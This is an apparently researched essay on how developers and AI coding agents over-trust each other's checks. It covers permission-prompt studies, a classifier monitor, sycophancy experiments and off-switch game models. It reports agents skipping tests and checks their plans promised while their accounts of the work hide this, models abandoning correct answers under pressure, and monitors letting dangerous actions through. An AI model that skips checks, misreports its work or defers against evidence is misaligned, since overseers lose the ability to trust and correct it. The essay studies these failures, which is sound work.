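The developer and the agent can each easily assume too much about what the other has checked. An approval prompt usually shows one command from a long series. The agent has read the files and error messages that led to the command, and the developer often has not, so the developer may assume that the agent has a good reason for it. The developer's approval looks the same to the agent whether the developer studied the command or pressed Enter out of habit. If the command deletes a folder, and the agent takes the approval to mean that nobody needs the folder, it has no reason to look inside first.

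According to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent is also under pressure to complete its task, so it may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle to get past. It then has little reason to question the developer's approval. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh suggest that designers rely on confirmation prompts anyway because adding one is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

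### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

The best measurement of how developers review agents' actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier would do this at least as well as a typical user.

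The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

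The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
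| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. They never saw the classifier's results, so the most likely reason for this difference is that some dangerous commands were harder for both to recognise.

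The testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some of the drop may reflect which testers were still being measured at that stage, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

Approval from such an overseer is weak evidence that a plan is sound. In the invented example at the start, where 5% of plans were flawed, approval at the testers' overall rate would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 4.3%, and approval at their rate after 50 prompts would lower it only to about 4.8%.

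### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and its results favoured the change. It published the counts, so readers can check the comparison. However, it did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this study, and a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly supplies the missing information. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

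The testers differed from ordinary developers in ways that could push the result in either direction. They were not working on their own code, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do no real damage in a test environment. Developers with their own data at stake would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was watching them, and they had not spent months approving the same agent's commands without trouble. Both differences could have made them more careful than ordinary developers.

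The true rate for developers at work could therefore be much higher or somewhat lower. Even if they caught clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss about six in ten. Less obvious mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, would presumably be harder to catch.

### Where developers push back

According to Anthropic's August article, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Users could approve that many prompts and still be careful, since most commands are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, yet it refused 90.3% of a test set of actions that went too far. An approval rate is little help in estimating what share of bad requests a checker catches without knowing how many of the requests were bad.

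The contrast does show that developers are willing to say no to an agent. Requests to approve commands interrupt them many times a day, and the commands are technical and nearly always harmless. Plans arrive less often, at a natural pause, and describe in ordinary language what the agent will produce. Developers can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas judging a command may require knowledge of files they have never opened.

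Developers can reject a plan without having found a mistake in it. In Claude Code, the developer rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary redrafting. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what 16 developers requested when they reviewed plans in the standard plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Of the 54 requests, 12 were about the plan's presentation, 11 were for clarification and eight were about managing the agent or the session. Only seven corrected or added a software requirement.

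Interviews by the same researchers suggest that plan review can become a formality too. Six of ten practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. After repeated confirmations, one had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some expected to inspect the code later or knew they could undo the change, which is reasonable if they do inspect it and the change can be undone. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment at another company where engineers approved 82% of plans, so a rejection rate of 39% may not be typical.

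Plan review now matters more because it often replaces later checks. When Claude Code presents a plan, the developer can approve it and switch to auto mode, which removes the routine approval prompts. A developer who does this after skimming the plan has approved a long series of actions at once.

### Turning the prompts off

The 97% figure also leaves out commands that no longer produce a prompt. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules covering programs such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so such a rule allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

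Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command that began with "python". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy.

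A developer who writes such a rule approves commands that the agent has not yet proposed. This can be sensible for a disposable project, but some developers do it because they are tired of being interrupted, much as clinicians learn to click past trivial alerts.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

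Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 100,000 sessions in each mode included 24 with serious harm, the two modes would be equally dangerous. But if the systems flagged all 24 in each mode, and flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the totals needed to rule this out.

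The users may also have differed. Auto mode began as a research preview in March and became generally available only on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so people who used it in May and June had chosen to try a preview. Some harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that a developer's own rules allowed without a prompt. The comparison fits the idea that manual approval protects people poorly, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

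### Reviewers who see more of an agent's code

Developers outside these companies also seem to become less demanding with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which Felder and colleagues cite, links repeated exposure to agents' code with more approvals and fewer comments. The study tracked 400 people who reviewed agents' "pull requests" (proposed code changes) in publicly available projects and wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

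Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. When they divided each person's reviews into ten stages, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last. The proposed changes did not get smaller, so shorter submissions do not explain the trend.

Reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to about 39% in June. Over the same period, their approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

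Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. But a reviewer who reads good code carefully may have no objections or questions to leave as comments. The agents all received updates during the period, and the study did not directly measure whether their code improved. Reviewers also took longer to respond, and the median wait rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers suspect that the requests sat in a queue, but their data do not show how long anyone spent reading.

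The change was also not universal, as 28% of reviewers became less approving. Even in the later half, reviewers approved little more than a third of the time. Code review on these projects is therefore a more active check than permission prompts, although it may be getting weaker.

### When the plan stands in for the work

Felder and colleagues also cite interviews in which developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the same interviews in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that people's ability to oversee agents is declining. The original study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), makes more cautious claims. It describes what 17 experienced developers said in the summer of 2025, and a single round of interviews cannot show a decline. Twelve of the developers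 worked at the same technology company as the researchers.

These developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Several judged the result largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Others relied on tests and took a pass to mean the code was correct. When developers did not know a programming language or piece of software, they tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work.

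Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read. Not every developer took them. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and another checked agents' code more strictly than a colleague's. A third gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. That added confidence makes sense only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

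Felder and colleagues tested whether agents follow the plans that people approve. They had agents carry out all the accepted plans without supervision, then traced specific requests that the developers had added. The agents followed 11 of 18 requests with the standard plan modes. Most of the failures involved tests or final checks that the plan included but the agent never performed. A developer who trusted the plan would have believed that those checks were done.

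All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the required features. Yet one agent had stopped after finishing the part that runs on the server, leaving out the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Someone who relied on both the plan and the test results would have seen no sign that these changes were missing.

Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, is meant to make plans easier to check. It sets out the agent's assumptions and decisions separately, lets developers comment on each one, and attaches tests to each stage. With it, agents followed 31 of 33 requests, although the requests differed from those in the standard modes. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average instead of eight. Developers using Waypoint were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own, but did not do significantly better on a short quiz about the plan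 and the code. Their extra confidence may be justified if the tool produces better plans, but it is not good evidence that they understood the plans better.

### Planting errors to measure an overseer

Anthropic's experiment, like the flight-simulator studies, tested people by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting errors in agents' output, and cite airport security as a precedent.

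Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray images of real luggage that screeners examine. The screener responds as if the threat were real, and the system then reveals that it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could miss every one for years and still have no recorded misses. The planted images provide enough known threats to estimate a screener's catch rate, and they give screeners a reason to keep looking.

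An organisation could do the same with an agent's permission prompts, changing only what the developer sees, as in Anthropic's study, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. A developer who receives 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would face 20 tests in four working weeks. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. If the developer caught 12, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. A team that pooled its results would learn more, and sooner, about whether its approval step works.

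The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Developers who see only glaring examples, such as a command to erase an entire disk, may learn to spot only those. Planting a dangerous command also tests only whether developers notice something that is present. To test whether they notice a missing step, the organisation would have to remove a necessary one from a plan, such as copying the archive of invoices, and see who asks about it.

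Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a failed test could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that the testing is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. People afraid of failing might refuse anything unusual, which would raise their scores but make the agent useless. Counting how many harmless actions they refuse would reveal this. Testing also makes a team safer only if the team changes how it works in response to the results, such as learning that it catches 14% of dangerous commands.

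A similar test could measure the AI's deference to the overseer. An overseer would approve a plan with a known flaw, and researchers would compare how often the agent raised the problem with and without that approval. If approval made the agent less likely to mention a flaw it could otherwise find, the agent would be deferring in belief. None of the studies of coding agents described here ran this test.

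### A classifier in the developer's place

Anthropic has responded to weak human review by asking people for approval less often. Its auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026 and has since been extended to other plans. In auto mode, some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A classifier checks whether riskier actions are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the developer's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer takes over.

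The classifier is a fairly independent check. It receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, as the AI's reasoning did with some of the fact-checkers. In the company's tests, adding the explanations and file contents made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But the classifier, like the agent, is one of Anthropic's models, so it may miss some of the same problems.

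The classifier does less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier article, a version of it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it gave too much weight to the developer's earlier approval of a similar action.

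Of the evidence on coding agents, this comes closest to showing an AI relying on a person's approval. It fits deference in action better than deference in belief, because the classifier did not conclude that the action was safe. Still, a developer may approve something casually, expecting the classifier to stop anything dangerous, and the classifier may then allow a dangerous action because the developer approved something similar. Each would be relying on a check that the other had not made.

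The classifier also covers only part of what developers used to check. It isn't meant to judge whether the code works or the plan is complete. Suppose the company in the database example asks its agent, in auto mode, to move the customer records and then delete the old database. The deletion is destructive, but the user explicitly requested it, so the classifier would have good reason to allow it. It could not detect that the old database still held the invoices, because it does not read what the agent finds there. A developer who assumed the copy was complete because no warning appeared would be making an error of omission.

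The classifier also doesn't check changes to files inside the project, since developers can inspect and undo them later. This makes code review more important at a time when there is more code to review. Anthropic reports that among companies that adopted auto mode, people using it produced about 25% more pull requests. Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. A good classifier could have the same effect by removing most of the visible failures.

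Whether the classifier is an improvement depends on how carefully the developer was checking before. The classifier is very likely safer for someone who approves almost everything or has turned the prompts off. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

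Fewer prompts could also make people better at answering the ones that remain. OpenAI gives an illustration based on its own use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval under the old system. Its automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those, which left three for a person to deal with. Someone who sees three requests instead of 720 has time to study each one, and more reason to think it matters. But that person may know less about what the agent has been doing, and neither company reports how often people make the right decision when a request reaches them.

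## Language models that yield to a user's mistake

Anthropic's classifier sometimes let a dangerous action through because a developer had approved a similar one earlier. Researchers have run many experiments on models that yield to people, mostly under the name of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The mutual deference loop depends on a model examining a plan less because a person has approved it, and few of these experiments test for that.

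Suppose the overseer in the database example has approved the plan that leaves out the invoices. The AI could notice the gap, say nothing, and delete the old database. It could mention the gap in its report and delete the database anyway. Or it could take the approval as a sign that nothing is missing and never compare the two databases. The invoices are lost in all three cases, but only in the third is the AI clearly deferring in belief, because in the first two it knows about the gap.

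To tell these behaviours apart, an experimenter has to know what the model did, what it found and how thoroughly it checked.

### Giving up a correct answer

In the most common test, a model answers a question and the user then objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the released versions, which developers trained further to act as assistants. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user named a different answer instead, the released models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

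These results also suggest why the models yield. A model that treats an objection as evidence should yield less when it is sure of its answer. The released version of Qwen2.5 followed this pattern, but those of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 yielded to a named alternative about as readily when sure as when unsure. The study calls this compliance rather than an update on evidence. It is closer to deference in action, since nothing suggests that the user's remark changed what the model would otherwise have answered.

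Changing an answer can also be the right response. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no new content broke correct answers without repairing wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that models without enough room in their replies to finish reasoning tended either to change their answers or to keep them, regardless of whether they were right. With enough room, they corrected wrong answers more than they gave up right ones. Some of the high rates of yielding reported in this field may therefore come from tests that cut replies short. Whether an objection helps overall also depends on how often the model starts out right. A model that is right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix, so objections improve its accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

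In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient pressed a wrong diagnosis on a model for three turns. The models switched to it 23.2% of the time overall, and 32.1% of the time when it was close to the right diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close wrong diagnosis in only 15.7% of conversations, but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Most of its changes were to a diagnosis other than the patient's, so a test that counted only agreement with the patient would have missed them.

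These experiments involve conversation, but an agent acts over many steps. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in software that runs them as agents, with feedback loops and steps where the model reconsiders its work. Models were more sycophantic in this setting than in a single exchange, and the increase was sometimes larger for more capable models. Prompting an agent to reconsider can help it find a flaw, but it also gives the agent another opportunity to yield to the user.

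### Warning the user and helping anyway

A model can also correct a mistake and still help the person act on it. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction made up 5% or less of the text. For example, a patient who asks how to tell whether a dangerous change in diet is working may get a warning against the change along with instructions on what to monitor.

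The model has detected the flaw here, so it is not deferring to the user's belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) proposes that users may keep a false belief when a model mixes its correction with agreement or hedging, even though researchers would score the reply as not sycophantic. This is a hypothesis, but the dismissed warnings at UCSF make it plausible.

### Reviewing work that an expert has already judged

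Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, come closest to testing the effect of a stated approval. They studied AI judges, models that decide whether another AI agent has completed its task. The judges could read the agent's full record, run code and query databases, so they could check the result themselves. Four judges assessed tasks from five collections, first without any hint and then with a false note. According to the note, a "domain expert" had reviewed the work and determined with confidence that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict.

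The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the collection. In one task, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge without a note confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work with 99% confidence. The judge that read a note reporting failure also confirmed all 200 records but failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

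Other models then compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run to find out what had gone wrong. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the reversals were what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. In some of the rest, the judge invented a reason to agree, so it investigated less in at most a third of the reversals. Two smaller open-weight judges stopped early or invented evidence more often.

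Over-trust resembles the strong form of automation bias, because the judge had seen the contrary evidence. The judge may have deferred in belief, meaning that the expert's word changed its estimate, or only in action, meaning that it reported the verdict it thought the prompt called for. Its written reasoning cannot show which. But the judge did examine the work, and an overseer who read the reasoning as well as the verdict could have found the contradiction.

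A false approval probably does less damage than the headline figure suggests. On four of the five collections, notes that reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that reported success. In further tests on one Claude judge, a flat assertion had much more effect than a request to check, and a note attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A developer who clicks "approve" asserts very little, so the click may influence a model less than an expert's report would. But even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

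Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, ran a simpler test in which eight models looked for security holes in code. When the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", the share of real holes found fell by about 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3 Coder, compared with a neutral prompt. A milder statement, that the code had passed its security checks before merging, lowered their rates by only about 2 and 5 points. Neither statement made GPT 5.2 noticeably less likely to find holes.

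They also varied who was said to have written the code. Several open models found 7 to 17 points fewer holes when the code was attributed to a principal security engineer. Claude's results barely changed overall, and GPT 5.2 found slightly more holes.

These results do not show that the models read the code less carefully. Across all the contexts that Shahriar and colleagues tried, false alarms rose and fell almost exactly in step with the number of real vulnerabilities found. The models became more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better or worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. They also gave each verdict in a single reply with an explanation of at most ten words, which left no record of how carefully they had checked.

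### When a model looks less

*Trusting the Tool*, mentioned earlier, comes closer to measuring whether models check the code themselves. The models read code along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. The false notes either listed a missing safety check as present or listed a present one as missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

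One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could have caught most of the false assurances during the original audit, but often had not checked them. According to *Trusting the Tool*, the likely reason is that an assurance ends the search. Someone told that a check is missing from the code will naturally look for it, but someone told that it is present seems to have no reason to look.

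This appears to conflict with Brown and colleagues' findings, in which judges gave way more often to claims of failure. The kind of claim may explain the difference, because a warning about one line of code is easy to test and reject, whereas someone told that a whole task has failed can nearly always find something to criticise.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured effort directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, and Lijo counted the lookups. In the prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each error that reached the client counted as ten hours. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told some reviewers that the AI that wrote them erred only 3% of the time.

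The misinformed reviewers made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and 29 of the 40 made none. Wrong figures reached the client in 9 of their 40 briefs (22.5%), compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. With a 30% error rate, 12 of the 40 drafts were flawed, so the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Every misinformed reviewer that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, so the reviewers were still able to recognise errors.

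The reviewer behaved sensibly given the information it had, but the 3% figure it received was wrong. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. In the invented example at the start, approval from a careful overseer lowered the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 2%. When Lijo truthfully told reviewers that the error rate was 5%, just over half of them checked every line. At 2%, three in four checked nothing. A single approval could therefore lead a reviewer like this to stop checking, if it believed that the overseer had looked.

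| Study | Source of the false assurance or verdict | How it measured examination | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | A "domain expert" | Compared records of the investigation | Claude judges mostly investigated, then deferred |
| Shahriar and colleagues | An automated analysis | Did not measure it | Most models flagged less code, good and bad |
| *Trusting the Tool* | An analysis tool | Asked one model to check the claims separately | It often accepted claims it could refute |
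| Lijo | A low stated error rate for the AI that wrote the draft | Counted lookups | The reviewer looked much less |

None of these experiments tests the third behaviour in the form the loop requires, because none had a person approve a model's own flawed plan and then measured how carefully the model examined it before acting. In the two that show models checking less, the assurance came from a tool or a statistic. Brown and colleagues used an expert's assurance, but it was about another agent's work, and their strongest judges mostly kept checking. Lijo's design could test this behaviour if a person's approval replaced the stated error rate.

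*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a related hint. In 21,120 runs, coding agents got worse results with a poor plan than with no plan, so they evidently did not repair all the flaws in the plans they received. But the study doesn't show whether they noticed the flaws, and nobody told them that a person had approved the plan.

Newer models do not clearly do better. Brown and colleagues found that a judge's capability did not predict how well it resisted the note. In *Trusting the Tool*, Kimi K3 lost 19 points when given false assurances. The earlier Kimi K2.6 lost almost nothing, but only because it called nearly all code vulnerable regardless of the notes. *FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic when given no special instructions.

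### Checks that a model promises and skips

An overseer may approve a plan because it includes a check. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied whether models carry out such checks. Six models had to open 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could read many files at once. With the default wording, "check these files", no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but bypassed it all ten times.

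When asked to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but they followed an instruction to mask private data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no shortcut tool, so convenience alone does not explain the failures. Shin blames training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does. A written reason appears in the answer, but the order in which the model scanned and masked the data may not.

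Shin also argues mathematically that such training makes the gap inevitable. The argument shows that a reward based only on text cannot favour a model that performs the check over one that merely claims to, but it doesn't follow that training will produce the model that merely claims to. Changing the wording also closed most of the gap for four of the six models, which reached 90% to 100% compliance with an explicit "do NOT batch read". GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. These are older models, and Shin was the study's only author, so the default figure of 0% is a poor guide to current agents.

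More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Felder and colleagues' agents, described in the previous section, also left out tests from their approved plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of agent failures. An agent broke an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and departed from an expected or agreed course in 11.5%. These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often agents do either.

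A model that skips a check without being influenced by anyone's approval is not deferring, but it still feeds the loop by giving the overseer a false reason to approve. The overseer may not be able to tell from the agent's account of its work that the check was skipped. Shin asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether the model had followed the procedure in each session, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. The log of the model's actions showed almost perfectly whether the procedure was followed. In the database example, an overseer could look in the log for the command that compares the two databases instead of relying on the agent's statement that the comparison succeeded.

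### How training could strengthen the loop

The studies so far take a model as it is, but people's approvals can also shape the next one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could make oversight steadily worse:

1. An overseer who has reviewed many plans gets tired and approves quickly, accepting any explanation that reads fluently.
2. The developers count the approval as a success and use it to evaluate or train the agent.
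3. Training then favours whatever wins approval from tired people, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Those plans give the next overseer even less reason to look closely, and the cycle repeats.

This result can occur without anyone intending it whenever developers want careful scrutiny but measure approval, because a tired reviewer's approval looks the same in the data as a careful reviewer's. If the same training rewards quick, approved work, it could also teach an AI agent to stop raising doubts, or to stop looking for them, since raising a doubt after approval delays the task and may annoy the user.

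Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop and have no data testing it, but other studies support some of its steps. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which supports the step about fatigue. *Not One Belief* cites research by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to human judgments that reward agreement, which supports the step about training. The comparison of base and released models also suggests that training after the base stage contributes to yielding, but it does not isolate human approval as the cause.

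*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of a study published in *Science* in 2026, examined whether people prefer such models. Across the 11 models tested, AI affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic. But the experiments concerned personal advice, including participants' own conflicts with other people, and someone who likes hearing that they were right in an argument may still want an agent to point out a missing archive.

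There is no evidence yet that approvals from tired overseers change how an agent writes its plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. A stronger test would train one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of people's sessions and another on approvals from the end, then compare how many flaws a fresh reviewer finds in each copy's plans.

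User complaints and changes in training could weaken the cycle. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too much, so obvious flattery can provoke a correction. An easily skimmed plan is less likely to provoke one, because the people who skim it have nothing to complain about until something goes wrong. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from AI models, which makes tired people's approvals matter less. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also makes human feedback less able to correct a model that is going wrong.

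### Getting models to check again

Developers can reduce sycophancy, sometimes with very little effort. *Not One Belief* cites earlier work that reduced it by training on simple artificial examples. In *FIGS*, a system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic. But it also made seven of them significantly worse in the opposite direction, with cold or paternalistic replies, and about half of these new failures were severe. Such replies matter less from an agent reporting on a database than from one talking to a distressed user.

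Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this line, the false note overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But notes also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so a general warning might be less effective.

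Similar warnings did not reliably help in other experiments. Lijo told some reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, and 26 of 40 called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing. In *Trusting the Tool*, presenting the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain shrank to a statistically insignificant 7 points on new code.

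The type of failure may explain why. Brown and colleagues' judge usually already had the right evidence and only needed to trust it, so a line of text could be enough. The reviewers in the other two studies had not looked, and telling them to be sceptical gave them nothing specific to do. Shin's more successful instructions named an exact action. A single correction during the session also restored the procedure in all 30 cases where Shin tried it under the default wording.

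Another option is to make the check a separate step. *Trusting the Tool* had a model verify each assurance in its own request, then showed the auditor which claims the code contradicted. In a test the researchers had planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, and did not lower it when they were true. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and could have been due to chance. The method also doubles the number of requests.

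An even simpler approach is to hide the assurance from the checker. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review, in which removing misleading descriptions of the code restored the model's ability to detect flaws, while warning it about the descriptions did not. Developers could do the same with approvals by having a separate model check an agent's plan without being told whether anyone has approved it.

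## Game models of when the AI should ask and the human should look

How much weight an AI should give an approval depends on how well its overseer checks, which may depend on what the overseer expects of the AI. Game theory studies such interdependent choices. In the main models of oversight, each party does what is best for its own goals, given what it believes. The failures these models predict can therefore happen without flattery or tiredness.

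### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action it is considering would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The human can judge the action but could not have written down their preferences in advance.

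If the human always chooses correctly, an AI that wants to help never does worse by waiting than by acting or switching itself off, because the human presses the switch only when the action would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

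In a hypothetical example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. Waiting for an overseer who allows every good action and blocks every bad one is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the overseer still allows every good action but catches only a share *d* of bad ones, waiting is worth 3 + 6*d*.

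Now suppose the AI can also run its own check before asking. The check lowers the payoff by 1 and catches half of the bad actions, independently of the overseer. Checking and then waiting is worth 5 + 3*d*.

| Overseer's catch rate (*d*) | Ask without checking | Check, then ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 | 5 |
| 33% | 5 | 6 |
| 67% | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 9 | 8 |

The AI's own check is worthwhile only when *d* is below two-thirds. When *d* is higher, the AI is right to leave the checking to the overseer. But if the AI believes its overseer catches 90% of bad actions when the actual rate is 14%, about the rate for Anthropic's testers, it will ask without checking. That is worth 3.8, whereas checking first would have been worth 5.4.

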